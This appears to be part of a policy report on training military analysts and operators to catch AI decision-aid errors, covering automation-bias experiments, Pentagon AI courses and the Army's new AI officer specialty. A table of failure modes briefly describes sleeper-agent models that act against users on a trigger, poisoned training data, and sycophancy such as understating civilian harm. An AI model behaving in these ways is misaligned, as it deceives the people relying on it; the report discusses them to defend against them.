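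For people who cannot do a task themselves, practice at it looks more promising than lessons about AI. The civilians who were close to guessing had no basis for judging the aid's answer, and a lecture on machine learning would not have taught them to recognise features such as wing tips. The cadets had more practice, which may be the most important difference between the groups. The evidence for this is indirect, but it agrees with Bainbridge's point that a supervisor needs independent grounds for judging a computer's result.

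The Australian result suggests that training should instead show trainees who trust their own eyes how often they misjudge what they see. An instructor could show them the clips in which they shot someone holding a camera, together with the label that would have corrected them, and then clips in which the label was wrong. The aim would be to teach them when to check the label. Telling them only that labels can be wrong gives them an excuse to ignore correct ones.

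The Israeli result partly supports changing the software instead of training the user. Showing more information on the screen closed the gap between intelligence from AI and intelligence from humans, apparently without any training. Operators would still need to learn how to use that information. The analyst looking at the lorry with the crane, for example, might need to check whether the system's sources are independent or all derive from the same misleading image.

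The cadets' response to information about testing suggests that operators should also be taught to check whether a system has passed tests under conditions like the current ones. They can often find this out even when they can't tell whether a particular recommendation is right, which is most of the time. Instructors could give trainees the test records of two systems, one of which has never worked with snow on the ground, and see whether they rely on that system less when there is snow.

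## Practising with an imperfect aid: what training experiments find

The comparison of cadets and civilians could not isolate the effect of training. Experiments that train some participants and not others give better evidence of that effect. Researchers have run several, mostly with students in simulators, and have usually tested participants within hours of the training.

### Making good habits compulsory at first

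Operators like to choose when to use an automated aid but seldom choose well, and they usually make decisions with too little evidence. Patton, Clegg and colleagues (2025) tried to correct both habits with hands-on training in *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes*. Participants used a machine-learning aid to help them collect evidence about how ships were moving. At first they had to gather a lot of evidence and use the aid. Afterwards they chose how much to gather and when to switch the aid on.

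*Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, an earlier experiment with a similar task, shows why the two habits belong together. Participants had to identify a hostile ship among several from its movements. After each move, a simple algorithm counted how often each ship had moved as a hunting or shadowing ship would. From the sixth move, once it had enough evidence, it highlighted the most suspicious ship in yellow, and it grew more accurate with each later move. Participants who decided early therefore had less evidence of their own and a less reliable aid.

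Once Patton's participants were free to choose, they gathered less evidence and used the aid less than the training had required, but they still did better than in unaided trials. Patton and colleagues conclude that briefly experiencing the best behaviour may be a workable way to train operators who want to keep their freedom to decide.

A gain over unaided trials is weak evidence for the training, because a useful aid should help even people who never had to practise with it. A fairer comparison is with people who have the same aid and the same freedom from the start. The drift also suggests that if a course makes analysts open a second source for every target, some will probably stop once nobody requires it. The study was mainly about getting people to use a helpful aid enough, which is a different problem from getting them to notice when it is wrong.

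### Practising with faults

In failure-exposure training, trainees experience the system's faults during practice instead of only hearing about them. Dietrich Manzey's group at the Berlin Institute of Technology developed this approach with a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something breaks, an automated aid raises an alarm, names the fault and recommends a repair. The operator can check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs, but must click to see each reading, which disappears after ten seconds. Checking therefore takes effort, and the software records how much the operator checks.

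In the group's first experiment, some trainees received false diagnoses during practice, while the experimenters only told the others that the aid could fail. The trainees who had received false diagnoses later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not watch the system more closely when the aid was silent. The training did not eliminate commission errors.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, then tested the opposite failure, in which an alarm does not sound. They taught 23 engineering students to find and repair faults by hand, then introduced the aid and warned them all to cross-check it. For about half the students, the aid missed two of the ten faults during practice. The experimenter gave these students feedback every 20 minutes to make sure they noticed the misses.

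In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. The groups were tiny, but eight of the ten students who had only received the warning (80 per cent) missed it too, against two of the 11 who had practised with missed alarms (18 per cent). When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, 22 per cent of the warned students and 18 per cent of the others missed it. The warned students had apparently learned from one real failure what the others had learned in practice, but in a headquarters that failure might mean missing a real missile launcher.

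The aid misdiagnosed the last fault, and 74 per cent of the students accepted its answer, with almost no difference between the groups. Practice with missed alarms had taught students to watch the gauges when the aid gave no alarm, but not to doubt the aid when it gave a diagnosis. The students who caught the false diagnosis had looked at 89 per cent of the relevant readings on the earlier faults, compared with 49 per cent among those who accepted it.

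Bahner and colleagues find this partly encouraging, because it shows that people can trust one function of a device and distrust another, as calibrated reliance requires. But it also makes training more laborious, because trainees have to experience failures of each function. An analyst who has practised with mislabelled cranes may question labels more carefully but still not search for launchers that the software has left unmarked.

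### Looking without seeing

The Berlin group's larger experiment tested how long one bad experience protects people. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, recruited 88 engineering students and admitted only those who had passed a test of finding faults without the aid, so a lack of basic skill is unlikely to explain their errors. The experimenters warned all of them to check every diagnosis. Half then received a false diagnosis at the start of the session. Everyone then worked through either five or 20 correct diagnoses before the aid gave a wrong one.

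Nine of the 44 students who had not experienced the early failure accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis (20 per cent), compared with two of the 44 who had (4.5 per cent). The early failure also lowered students' trust in the aid, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Their checking stayed high throughout, at 97 per cent of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92 per cent in the group without an early failure.

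A single failure changed behaviour and trust came back, which partly answers Bainbridge's objection to artificial failures. However, neither Berlin paper reports how often students rejected correct diagnoses, so the training could also have produced some unnecessary doubt.

The evidence that the protection lasts is weaker than the overall result suggests. Among students who worked for half an hour before the critical failure, six of the 22 without the early experience made the error, and none of the 22 with it did. Among those who worked for two hours, three without the early experience made the error, and two with it did. Nearly all of the benefit came from the shorter sessions, which could be chance with so few errors, but the experiment does not establish that one early failure still prevents commission errors two hours later.

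Reichenbach and colleagues also asked students what they had seen just before they decided. Of the 11 who accepted the wrong diagnosis, six had not opened all the readings they needed. The other five had opened them all, but four could not correctly recall what they had looked at, and three of those four said that a nitrogen flow was normal when it was much too low. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

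A log of clicks can therefore make checking look more thorough than it is. If an instructor only requires the analyst to open last week's picture of the lorry, she may learn to open it and move on. Asking her to report what the lorry is doing in that picture would test whether she has taken it in.

No comparable trial of failure exposure appears to be public, either with a modern AI aid or with working intelligence or cyber analysts. Monitoring a simulated life-support system resembles these analysts' work in some respects, since both involve diagnosis from several sources. But the simulator always contained readings that settled the question, while intelligence analysts often lack such conclusive evidence.

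### Telling people about their own tendency

Warning people about over-reliance costs much less than training them in a simulator. In a further experiment, Skitka compared three kinds of instruction given to 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs on simulated flight tasks. Skitka told one group that they could check the aid's directives against their instruments, and a second group that they must. A third group also learned about people's tendency to rely too much on such aids, the errors that result and how to prevent them.

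Students who learned about the tendency followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong directives, compared with 3.31 for those ordered to check and 3.84 for those told only that they could check. The explanation made no difference to omission errors, perhaps because people need a habit of scanning the instruments to notice unannounced events. Adding the word "Verify" to every directive had no effect, and neither did adding a second crew member.

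Telling people about their own weakness may work better than telling them only that the aid can fail, as in Skitka's other experiment. Even so, the best-instructed students accepted 43 per cent of the wrong directives. The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Skitka's result is compatible with that if "prevented" means eliminated, but the review does not show that instruction achieves nothing.

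*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports more recent experiments. In the first, 175 university students classified fictitious tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI labelled 60 samples and was wrong about ten of them, always those with 40 per cent dark and 60 per cent light cells. The students then classified 25 more samples without the AI. Before starting, some had read that 20 per cent of its recommendations were wrong, some that 80 per cent were correct, and some nothing about its accuracy.

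| What students read | Errors on the affected samples with AI | Errors on the same kind of sample afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 80 per cent are correct | 20% | 13% |
| Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |

The warning did not make students worse on the samples that the AI labelled correctly. But some of the differences in the table are not statistically significant. The group that read about errors did significantly better than the uninformed group only in the second half of the AI phase. Its advantage over the group that read "80 per cent correct" could easily be chance, so the experiment does not show that the negative wording works better than the positive one. The differences after the AI was removed were not significant either.

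The right-hand column, however, suggests that the uninformed students also learned the AI's mistake. Without the AI, they misclassified 19 per cent of the affected samples, but only 3 per cent of the equally difficult samples with the proportions reversed. An analyst who works for months with software that confuses cranes with launchers might similarly start to confuse them herself, and would then make the same error in a test without the software.

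The uninformed students also made the most accurate estimate of how often the AI was wrong, at 22 per cent against a true rate of 17 per cent. A user who knows a system's overall error rate still does not know which of its answers to reject. To teach that, an instructor would have to describe the kind of case in which the system fails.

Vicente and Matute then tested a general warning about errors and bias in AI, which reduced how much of the AI's bias students acquired. Their third experiment added a group who worked without any AI. Even students who had read the warning made more errors with the AI than this group made without it. The task was easy enough for people to do well alone, so a biased aid could do little to help them. For such tasks, removing the aid may protect people better than any warning.

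### Feedback on each decision

Feedback after each decision should help in a way that a warning cannot, because the operator learns whether she was right to follow the system in that case and, over many cases, can learn where it tends to fail. Hawley's team wanted this kind of correction for Patriot crews.

The experiments on failure exposure do not separate the effect of feedback from the effect of the failures themselves. Bahner and colleagues told trainees about the faults they had failed to detect, and the life-support simulator also gave feedback. If a trainee accepted a false diagnosis and sent the wrong repair order, the alarm stayed red and she had to control the damaged subsystem by hand until she found the right order.

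Copying the method without the feedback is therefore risky. A trainee who accepts a planted error and never finds out has seen the software apparently succeed again. Intelligence work rarely has an equivalent of the red alarm, and months may pass before anyone learns what the lorry was carrying, if anyone does. Instructors can get around this by using old cases with known answers, though these may be easier than current ones because analysts were able to resolve them.

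### Answering before the AI does

An organisation can also require the operator to record her own answer before the software shows its own. She then has to examine the evidence, and any disagreement becomes visible. If she sees the software's answer first, she may look only for features that fit it.

Requiring people to answer before they see the AI's output does not remove the influence of wrong advice. In the radiography study *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, readers interpreted images and then saw the AI's decision and a heatmap. When the AI was right, their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 points among students. Students also became 3.4 points less accurate on images that contained an abnormality. Participants in the aircraft exercise at West Point also had to answer first, and some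 still abandoned a correct answer.

These are before-and-after comparisons among people who all answered before seeing the AI's decision. They do not show whether the same readers would have done worse if they had seen it at once. A commander considering the answer-first rule would need to know that. The larger losses among students suggest that answering first protects people less when they have little confidence or skill to defend their answer.

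Answering first is one of a group of techniques called cognitive forcing functions, which make users think before deciding whether to accept a machine's output. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared several of them in AI-assisted writing. Participants judged AI-generated plans and drafts for five projects, three of which contained errors inserted by the researchers. The study counted both the faulty drafts that participants accepted and the unnecessary corrections they made to sound ones, so a technique could not score well merely by making users suspicious. Most differences in over-reliance between the techniques were not statistically significant.

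Such techniques may disappoint because they take effort. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of research on how people make decisions with AI, reports mixed results from attempts to improve reliance and notes that people weigh the benefit of thinking harder against the effort required. A tired analyst can satisfy an answer-first rule by typing a guess. The rule also takes time to follow, so it suits a planned strike better than a Patriot engagement with ten seconds to decide.

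### Whether the lessons last and carry over

For an armed force, a training effect matters only if it lasts until the operator needs it, probably months later and perhaps on different software. The experiments give very little information about whether it does.

| Method | How it should work | Best result | Evidence that it lasts or carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling people about automation bias | They recognise the tendency in themselves | 2.59 of six wrong directives followed, against 3.84 | Skitka tested the same task in the same session |
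| Showing faults | They experience what happens when they do not check | 18 per cent missed the first silent failure, against 80 per cent | More checking for two hours, but no carry-over between alarms and diagnoses |
| Feedback on each decision | They learn which kinds of output to trust | No separate estimate | None |
| Answering first | They form a view before the AI can influence it | No estimate against seeing the AI first | None, and the rule may help only while it applies |

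The failure-exposure result is the largest, but it comes from 21 people and one missed alarm. It also measures a different error from Skitka's, so the table can't be used to rank the methods. The methods could well complement each other. An instructor might explain the tendency, let the trainee make the mistake, immediately show her what she missed, and have her record her own answer in the next case. None of these experiments tested that combination.

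What students learned about one function of the aid did not carry over to another, so such lessons seem less likely to transfer to a new system. The students may have been sensible, since they had no evidence that an aid with unreliable alarms also gave unreliable diagnoses. But the same reasoning could mislead an operator after a software update. If she has learned to distrust labels on cranes, and the new version recognises cranes but confuses buses with launchers, she will spend her time checking the wrong vehicles. The failures used in training would need to change whenever the system's failures do, and someone would have to test each release to identify them.

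## AI courses for a whole armed force

Failure-exposure training needs a simulator, an instructor and hours of each trainee's time. The US Defense Department has nearly three million employees and service members, and it has mostly offered them cheaper, general courses about AI, often online and sometimes shorter than an hour. These courses could reach an analyst who might forward the wrong lorry as a target, but nobody appears to have measured whether they make that mistake less likely.

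### Six groups of learners

In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2020, the US Congress told the Department of Defense to develop a strategy for teaching AI to service members in relevant occupations. The department's AI Education Strategy, published in September 2020, sorted the whole workforce into six groups with different needs: people who lead, drive, create, embed, facilitate or employ AI.

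Educators at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who designed courses for the Air Force merged these into three groups. Those who lead or drive AI make strategic decisions. Those who create or embed it are technical staff who build AI tools or run them for others. Those who facilitate or employ it, including our analyst, mostly work with finished tools.

Dividing people this way is sensible because a commander needs to know when to authorise a system, an engineer how to test it, and an analyst where its labels tend to be wrong. The teaching methods also varied, and included open online courses, live sessions in small groups, and a final project on the job.

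GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an audit of the department's AI workforce, lists the strategy's four priorities: AI awareness for senior leaders, a common foundation for digital staff, teams to deliver AI tools, and a system for certifying and tracking AI talent. Only the common foundation was likely to reach an analyst who only uses the software.

### What the department delivered

The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), then the US Defense Department's central AI office, began with pilot programs in AI education. One of its officials expected "hundreds of thousands" of people to get some AI training eventually, according to DefenseScoop's *JAIC piloting artificial intelligence education for DOD*.

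The early courses were far smaller, with about 1,200 employees taking an introductory pilot in August 2022. Of those who answered the department's survey, 91 per cent said the pilot had broadened their understanding of AI and 97 per cent called it relevant to their role, according to Nextgov's *DOD launches platform to educate workforce on AI basics* (2023). These ratings suggest that participants liked the course, but people who feel they understand AI better can still accept a wrong label from an AI system.

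In October 2022 the Air Force and MIT started a course for commanders, senior non-commissioned officers and civilian leaders. More than 1,400 people applied for 200 places, according to the DAF-MIT AI Accelerator (2022), which ran the course. The organisers selected applicants to form a varied group. They could instead have filled some places by lottery and later compared the people who got in with similar applicants who did not.

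The 2023 course catalogue from JAIC's successor, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2023), included two- and three-day sessions run by universities and access to MIT Horizon, an online library about new technologies. That November, the department opened the library to anyone with a military email address through a platform called Digital On-Demand.

The department does not seem to have published how many people enrolled in or finished the courses, or what the training cost. C4ISRNET (2023) reported that it sought $1.8 billion for AI in fiscal year 2024, but that sum covers much more than courses.

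### An AI workforce the department could not count

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up, called the Defense Department's shortage of AI talent one of the greatest obstacles to being ready for AI by 2025. Two years later, the Government Accountability Office found that the department could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which posts needed AI skills.

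In 2021, JAIC interviewed staff at 16 defence organisations. Eleven of the organisations said they had not started on an AI workforce strategy partly because the AI workforce had not been defined. JAIC also surveyed civilians who said they did AI work. More than a quarter of the 93 who replied were operations researchers and a few were meteorologists, so a count of computer scientists alone would have missed them.

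By August 2023 the department had approved five AI work roles, each a set of tasks with the skills they require. It had not entered these roles in its personnel databases, created a qualification programme or updated its guidance, and it had not assigned responsibility for these steps or set a timetable. Officials later told GAO that they would enter the roles by September 2026 but needed more money to do so. They also said they would complete their response to a related recommendation by March 2027. By September 2025 GAO had received no further information, and all three of its recommendations were still open, though one had been partly addressed.

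This finding mainly concerns specialists, so it does not show that courses for ordinary users failed. But the same gap in the records probably affects those users. If the department does not know which posts involve relying on AI output, it cannot check whether the people in them have had suitable training. CSET's *The DOD's Hidden Artificial Intelligence Workforce* proposed that the department could record which of the six groups each post belongs to by using a two-digit function code that every post already has but the department seldom uses.

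### Chat tools for everyone

In December 2025 the department launched GenAI.mil, a portal that gives staff commercial chatbots for unclassified work. It opened with Google's Gemini and passed one million users in just over a month, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Tinker AI workshop draws overflow crowd*. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told every member of the department to use AI daily and called it a "teammate".

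The Department of War, as it now calls itself, offered free training "designed to build confidence in using AI". DefenseScoop (2026) reported in June that 50,000 people had signed up and that there was still a waiting list. The department's GenAI.mil portal had almost 1.7 million users by early July (Kelley, 2026). The number of people who had signed up for training therefore equalled about 3 per cent of users, although it may leave out people who used on-demand lessons.

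The Marine Corps requires every Marine, active or reserve, to finish an AI course by 31 December 2026. The 45-minute online course introduces AI through interviews with experts, according to Military Times' *Marines mandate servicewide AI training by year's end* (2026). A spokesman said it would promote awareness of the tool rather than technical expertise. The Corps is also developing intermediate and advanced courses.

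Officials tend to describe training as a way to get people to use the tools. Major Christopher Clark, who leads the Marine Corps' work on AI, said in July 2026 that some Marines were very hesitant and that training was "driving the adoption", according to MeriTalk's *Training, Leadership Key to Expanding GenAI.mil Adoption Across DOD*. He wanted leaders to show people how the tools could help with their daily tasks. That aim is reasonable, since people who avoid a useful tool rely on it too little, but increased use does not show that users catch the tool's mistakes.

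Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told DefenseScoop that he was comfortable with the safeguards because staff already follow similar rules when they use a web browser. He was talking about the average employee, not forces in combat. His comparison works for forbidden uses, such as searching for something the department does not allow, but less well for over-reliance. A browser takes a user to a page whose publisher she can judge, whereas a chatbot gives her a finished answer that she has to work out how to check.

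Department policy continues to emphasise wide use of AI. When the Department of War announced early in 2026 that it would add ChatGPT to the portal, it tied the decision to its new AI Acceleration Strategy and promised to continue training all personnel to bring AI into their daily work. In November 2026 the department made AI a "fundamental requirement" in training its cybersecurity staff (Vincent, 2026, *Pentagon elevates AI as a 'fundamental requirement' for cybersecurity staff training*).

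The 2020 education strategy is apparently still in effect, because CDAO still listed it on its website in July 2026. On the same page, CDAO suggested that leaders ask how they measure the effectiveness of their AI training. The department has not said publicly how it measures the effectiveness of its own courses.

### The duties behind the courses

The department last revised Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in January 2023. The directive requires the armed services to train operators and commanders to understand what a weapon's autonomous functions can do, and where they fail, in realistic conditions that include enemy interference. The training must cover the particular weapon, so a general lecture on AI would not be enough.

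In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a 2026 memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Anderson-Samways treat the directive as current policy and note that it does not cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks a commander's options. It therefore applies to a Patriot crew but not to an analyst who recommends a target for another person's weapon, although the analyst's mistake could kill just as many people.

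Under provision G of the Political Declaration on military AI, states should train staff well enough to understand a system's capabilities and limits, judge its use in context and reduce the risk of automation bias. But the Declaration is not legally binding and sets no minimum hours, test or standard, so a state could claim to have complied by showing its staff a short video.

### A proposal for operators, commanders and technical staff

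Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to update its training requirements so that operators, commanders and technical staff all know how decision-support systems fail and what can reduce the danger. The failures they list include technical ones that researchers have observed in experiments with advanced models, and human ones such as automation bias and deskilling. The memo does not match failures to groups, but some are clearly more relevant to one group than another.

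| Failure | What happens | Who has the best chance of noticing |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | An enemy corrupts the data, and the model learns subtle errors | Technical staff who test the system |
| Manipulated inputs | An enemy feeds the system false sensor data during operations | Operators with an independent source |
| Sleeper agent | A model behaves normally in tests, then acts against its users when a trigger appears | Technical staff, and perhaps nobody in time |
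| Sycophancy | The system gives users the answer they seem to want, such as a low estimate of civilian harm | Operators and commanders who ask the question in another way |
| Cognitive offloading | Staff gradually leave the reasoning to the system | Commanders who test their staff unaided |

Telling the analyst about poisoned data or sleeper agents might make her uneasy without giving her anything to do about them. She can learn to check for manipulated inputs, however, by comparing the software's label with a source the enemy is unlikely to have corrupted as well. The proposal would be stronger if it focused each group's lessons on the failures that group can act on. The memo also does not specify how long the training should last or how to test its results. The examinations and regular certification that CSET recommends would fill part of that gap.

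Besides training, Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the department to extend Directive 3000.09 to decision support, make a named person accountable for each engagement, and have operators carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage. These reviews take time as well as knowledge. If a system produces 50 targets a day and each check takes five minutes, one stage of review would occupy an analyst for more than four hours.

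### Japan and Britain

Japan's Ministry of Defense issued its first basic policy on AI in July 2024. The ministry intends to use AI to help commanders make decisions, but it warns of errors and bias and insists on human involvement because AI only assists human judgement. The Air Self-Defense Force has stressed literacy education, and researchers at the Maritime Self-Defense Force's staff college have called for more people well versed in AI analysis.

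Japan's policy stresses the risk of error more than the Pentagon's publicity for GenAI.mil, which is mostly about speed and daily use. But the policy is a statement of intent, and no figures on enrolment or results appear to be public, so it is not yet evidence that a more cautious policy produces more careful users.

Britain has used fiction to teach lessons about future threats, though not as a course for its whole force. Its Defence Science and Technology Laboratory commissioned stories from the science-fiction writers P. W. Singer and August Cole because it thought lessons had more impact in that form. In one story, *The AI of Beresford Bridge*, over-eager commanders experiment with AI systems and break the rules of warfare.

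A story can show how ambition or pressure leads a sensible officer to stop checking the AI's output, which is hard to convey in a list of biases. But a reader who recognises the mistake in a story may not notice when she makes it herself. The laboratory does not seem to have published a test of whether the stories change how people use AI.

### General lessons and particular systems

General knowledge about AI may not help with a particular system. The students in Bahner's study did not apply what they had learned about one function of an aid to another function of the same aid, and a chatbot and a targeting system differ much more than those two functions. A Marine may learn that chatbots sometimes invent regulations and that she should look up any they cite. That habit will help her in an office, but when she uses a targeting system, she cannot look up whether a lorry is carrying a crane.

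Lessons about a particular system's mistakes would be more useful, but they go out of date sooner. GenAI.mil opened with only Gemini, then added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). If the Marine Corps had recorded a lesson in May about one model's typical errors, it could have been obsolete before the last Marines took the course in December.

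Because advice such as "check the source" is general, it lasts longer but gives less help with any particular output. An armed force could ease this trade-off by putting general advice in a short introduction, which would seldom need to change, and teaching more specific advice separately.

Short courses may also raise people's confidence more than their skill. This would fit Horowitz and Kahn's curve, though they did not test a course. The Pentagon openly aims to build confidence. A compulsory course does this for everyone, which may help hesitant users whose work the tool would improve but could do harm among those who already accept its answers too readily.

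At the workshop at Tinker Air Force Base, one speaker argued that airmen have to learn AI by using it, not from slides. He was probably right, but practice that includes none of the chatbot's failures may mainly teach them to trust it.

### Why specialists are not enough

Given these weaknesses, an armed force might do better to spend the money on specialists, such as the officers in the US Army's new AI career field. The usual reply is that specialists cannot be present at every decision. One specialist for every 1,000 users of GenAI.mil would mean 1,700 specialists, and each would see mainly the problems that users reported. The analyst would still need training in what should make her suspicious and whom to call.

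A common course can also give staff a shared vocabulary for describing faults. Kathleen Kennedy, senior director of MIT Horizon, told C4ISRNET it was important for the department's employees to be "speaking the same language" about AI.

This reply is sound, but it does not show that everyone needs the same short course. The Marine Corps has roughly 200,000 active and reserve members, so 45 minutes each comes to about 150,000 hours, enough to give 3,750 operators a 40-hour week of practice on the system they use. A cook's 45 minutes cannot become targeting practice for someone else, but if instructors and equipment are scarce, an armed force should start with the people whose mistakes could kill someone. It would first have to identify their posts, which the Pentagon was still struggling to do even for its AI specialists.

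## The US Army's career field for AI officers

The US Army has begun to set up a separate career field for its AI experts, which the Defense Department as a whole had not finished doing. On 31 October 2025, the Army created an officer specialty for artificial intelligence and machine learning, coded 49B, and it announced the specialty publicly in December. If the field grows, it could supply people to find out where a system goes wrong before an analyst has to rely on it.

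### Who can become a 49B officer

The Army is filling the field with serving officers, who apply through the Volunteer Transfer Incentive Program. The programme lets active-duty officers move to another branch or field where the Army needs people. DefenseScoop's *Army creates AI career field, pathway for officers to join* gives the first application window as 5 January to 6 February 2026. Any officer eligible for the programme could apply, which in practice meant those with at least a few years of service. The Army listed no technical minimum but said officers with advanced academic and technical backgrounds would be particularly competitive.

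Those selected receive graduate-level training and practical experience in building, deploying and maintaining AI systems, according to the U.S. Army's *Army establishes new AI, machine learning career path for officers* (2025). The Army did not say how long the training would last or what it would cover. Federal News Network's *Army launches AI and machine-learning career path for officers* reports that officers owe three years of active duty after they finish training. The Army planned to move them into the field by 30 September 2026, the end of the fiscal year, and expected them to complete the transition during the following year. Even if it kept to that schedule, the first 49B officers have barely started, so there is no record of their work to judge.

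The Army does not appear to have published how many officers applied, how many it selected or where it first posted them. *Army creates new AI-focused career field for officers* (Slayton, 2026) noted that the Army had not announced a target either. The Army was more open about a new specialty for enlisted space soldiers, to which it transferred 600 people in October 2026 (Sampson, 2026, *US Army transfers 600 enlisted soldiers to Space Operations Branch*). Nearly 3,000 had applied, according to The Vanguard USA's *Army moves 600 soldiers into new enlisted space specialty*, so the Army took about one in five. Without the same figures for 49B, outsiders cannot tell whether the Army chose from many strong applicants or accepted almost everyone who qualified.

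### The proposed warrant officer track

The Army's first plans for 49B included warrant officers, technical specialists who rank between enlisted soldiers and commissioned officers. Internal documents described in *Army Creating New Artificial Intelligence-Focused Occupational Specialty and Officer Field* (2025) set out an enlisted specialty, an officer field, and a warrant officer track that would place technical experts "across formations". By December 2025 only the officer field was ready, and the Army said it was exploring the addition of warrant officers. It does not seem to have announced a start date for them since.

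The delay matters because a warrant officer, unlike most commissioned officers, can practise one skill for a whole career, as Hawley's team wanted Patriot operators to do.

The Army has introduced warrant officers in two related fields. In 2025 it created a robotics technician role, which includes some AI training, to advise brigades and special forces groups. In June 2026 at least seven sergeants from the Army Software Factory, a unit where soldiers write software for other soldiers, became software operations warrant officers. They had spent 12 months training and working on a development team (Morris, 2026, *Army Software Factory NCOs become warrant officers*). One of them, DJ Barroga, interviews users to find out whether their problem lies in the software or in how they work, then tells their commander. He expected his duties to stay the same but thought his new status would lead commanders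 to take his advice more seriously. Specialists will need that influence when they have to tell a colonel that a popular tool is unreliable.

### Earlier efforts to grow experts

In 2018 the Army set up an AI task force, which became the Artificial Intelligence Integration Center (AI2C). The center works with Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and its education programmes are the closest thing to a pilot for 49B. In FedTech (2025), Joseph Welch, a senior official at Army Futures Command, said that the Army's demand for AI skills far exceeded the supply.

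The AI Scholars programme began in 2019. Junior officers spend two years earning a graduate degree, mostly at Carnegie Mellon, and then normally spend two years building models and software at AI2C. About 20 officers start each year, and they owe at least five years of service after graduating. A companion programme trains AI technicians. The U.S. Army's *AFC recognizes Army AI Scholar and Technician Program graduates* describes one graduation ceremony attended by more than 40 people from the two programmes.

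*The Army Built an AI Talent Pipeline* (Fairbank, 2026), an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, is the fullest public account of the Scholars programme. Captain Nathaniel Fairbank is a graduate and supporter of the programme. He built CamoGPT, a secure chatbot that the Army had about two years before the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil. He writes that at AI2C, infantry officers built the best tools for infantry and logisticians built the best tools for logistics, because they had faced the problems themselves. The same mixture of skills should also help find a system's faults. For example, an engineer can calculate how often the software mislabels vehicles, but a former artillery officer is more likely to think of testing it on cranes.

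To train experts on a larger scale, the National Security Commission on AI proposed a US Digital Service Academy in 2021. It would be a degree-granting university modelled on the military academies, where students would pay no tuition and then work for the government as civilians for five years. Congress has not created the academy, but in a defence act passed in December 2022 it authorised a more modest scheme with a similar name, the Department of Defense Cyber and Digital Service Academy, which funds students at existing universities in return for work at the department. Scholarships are cheaper than a campus and quicker to start, but they rely on courses designed mainly for other employers, which are unlikely to spend much time on how a tired analyst uses a targeting system.

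### How a specialist could help the analyst

A corps of specialists would reduce over-reliance mainly by finding where a system fails and telling the people who use it. Suppose a 49B officer tests an analyst's software on 1,000 old images from the analyst's region whose contents are now known. The software gets 20 labels wrong, so it is 98 per cent accurate, and the analyst has little reason to check any particular label. The officer sorts the errors by type of scene and finds that 15 of the 20 come from farms and building sites. The figures below are invented and assume that each check takes five minutes.

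| Where the software applied the label | Labels | Wrong labels | Time to check them all | Checking time per error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farms and building sites | 50 | 15 | About 4 hours | About 17 minutes |
| Everywhere else | 950 | 5 | About 79 hours | About 16 hours |

The analyst can now concentrate on the 50 labels most worth checking. She can catch as many as three quarters of the errors with about a twentieth of the work, and she will find errors often enough to stay alert. This partly solves the problem that an accurate system makes checking feel pointless. If she stopped checking the other labels altogether, she would still miss the five errors among them.

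A developer's general test might not reveal the pattern. If the officer had tested only 100 images chosen at random, about five would have shown farms or building sites, and one or two of those would have been mislabeled. That is too few to distinguish a pattern from chance, so the officer has to collect extra images of the scenes that seem most likely to be mislabeled. This takes knowledge of both statistics and the local area.

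The officer can then turn the result into a rule, for example that nobody may forward a report of a launcher at a farm without opening an earlier picture of the site. The same images can serve as practice cases, in which trainees see the software label a crane as a launcher and learn immediately that the label is wrong. Bahner's students learned to watch for the kind of failure they had practised with, so an instructor needs to know which failures to include. After a software update, the officer would have to repeat the test and, if the software now made different errors, change the rule and the lessons.

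Sometimes a specialist should advise a commander to stop using an AI tool. If the enemy changes its camouflage and the error rate jumps, the commander needs somebody who can recognise the change and recommend a return to manual work until the software improves, even though the unit will find fewer real launchers in the meantime. A specialist who can identify which functions still work may spare the commander a choice between trusting everything and switching everything off, roughly the choice commanders faced with the Army's Patriot units in 2003.

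### Faster adoption as the stated purpose

The Army has promoted 49B mainly as a way to adopt AI faster. In its announcement, it said it wanted uniformed experts who could "accelerate the integration" of AI, and listed uses including faster battlefield decisions, better logistics and support for robots. Eve Sampson of Army Times also mentions better targeting. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has told the Army to have AI-driven command and control in its theatre, corps and division headquarters by 2027.

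None of these descriptions gives 49B officers a formal duty to check AI systems or the people who use them. The closest they come is general references to maintaining and managing systems, and Slayton's report that the officers will oversee the use of robots. An officer who maintains a system will probably notice some of its faults, but the Army has not said that a 49B officer must test a tool before a unit relies on it, or that anyone must act on the result. The Army defines the careers and duties of its specialties in more detail in Pamphlets 600-3 and 611-21, which are listed on its personnel pages, so a checking duty could exist even though the publicity doesn't mention it.

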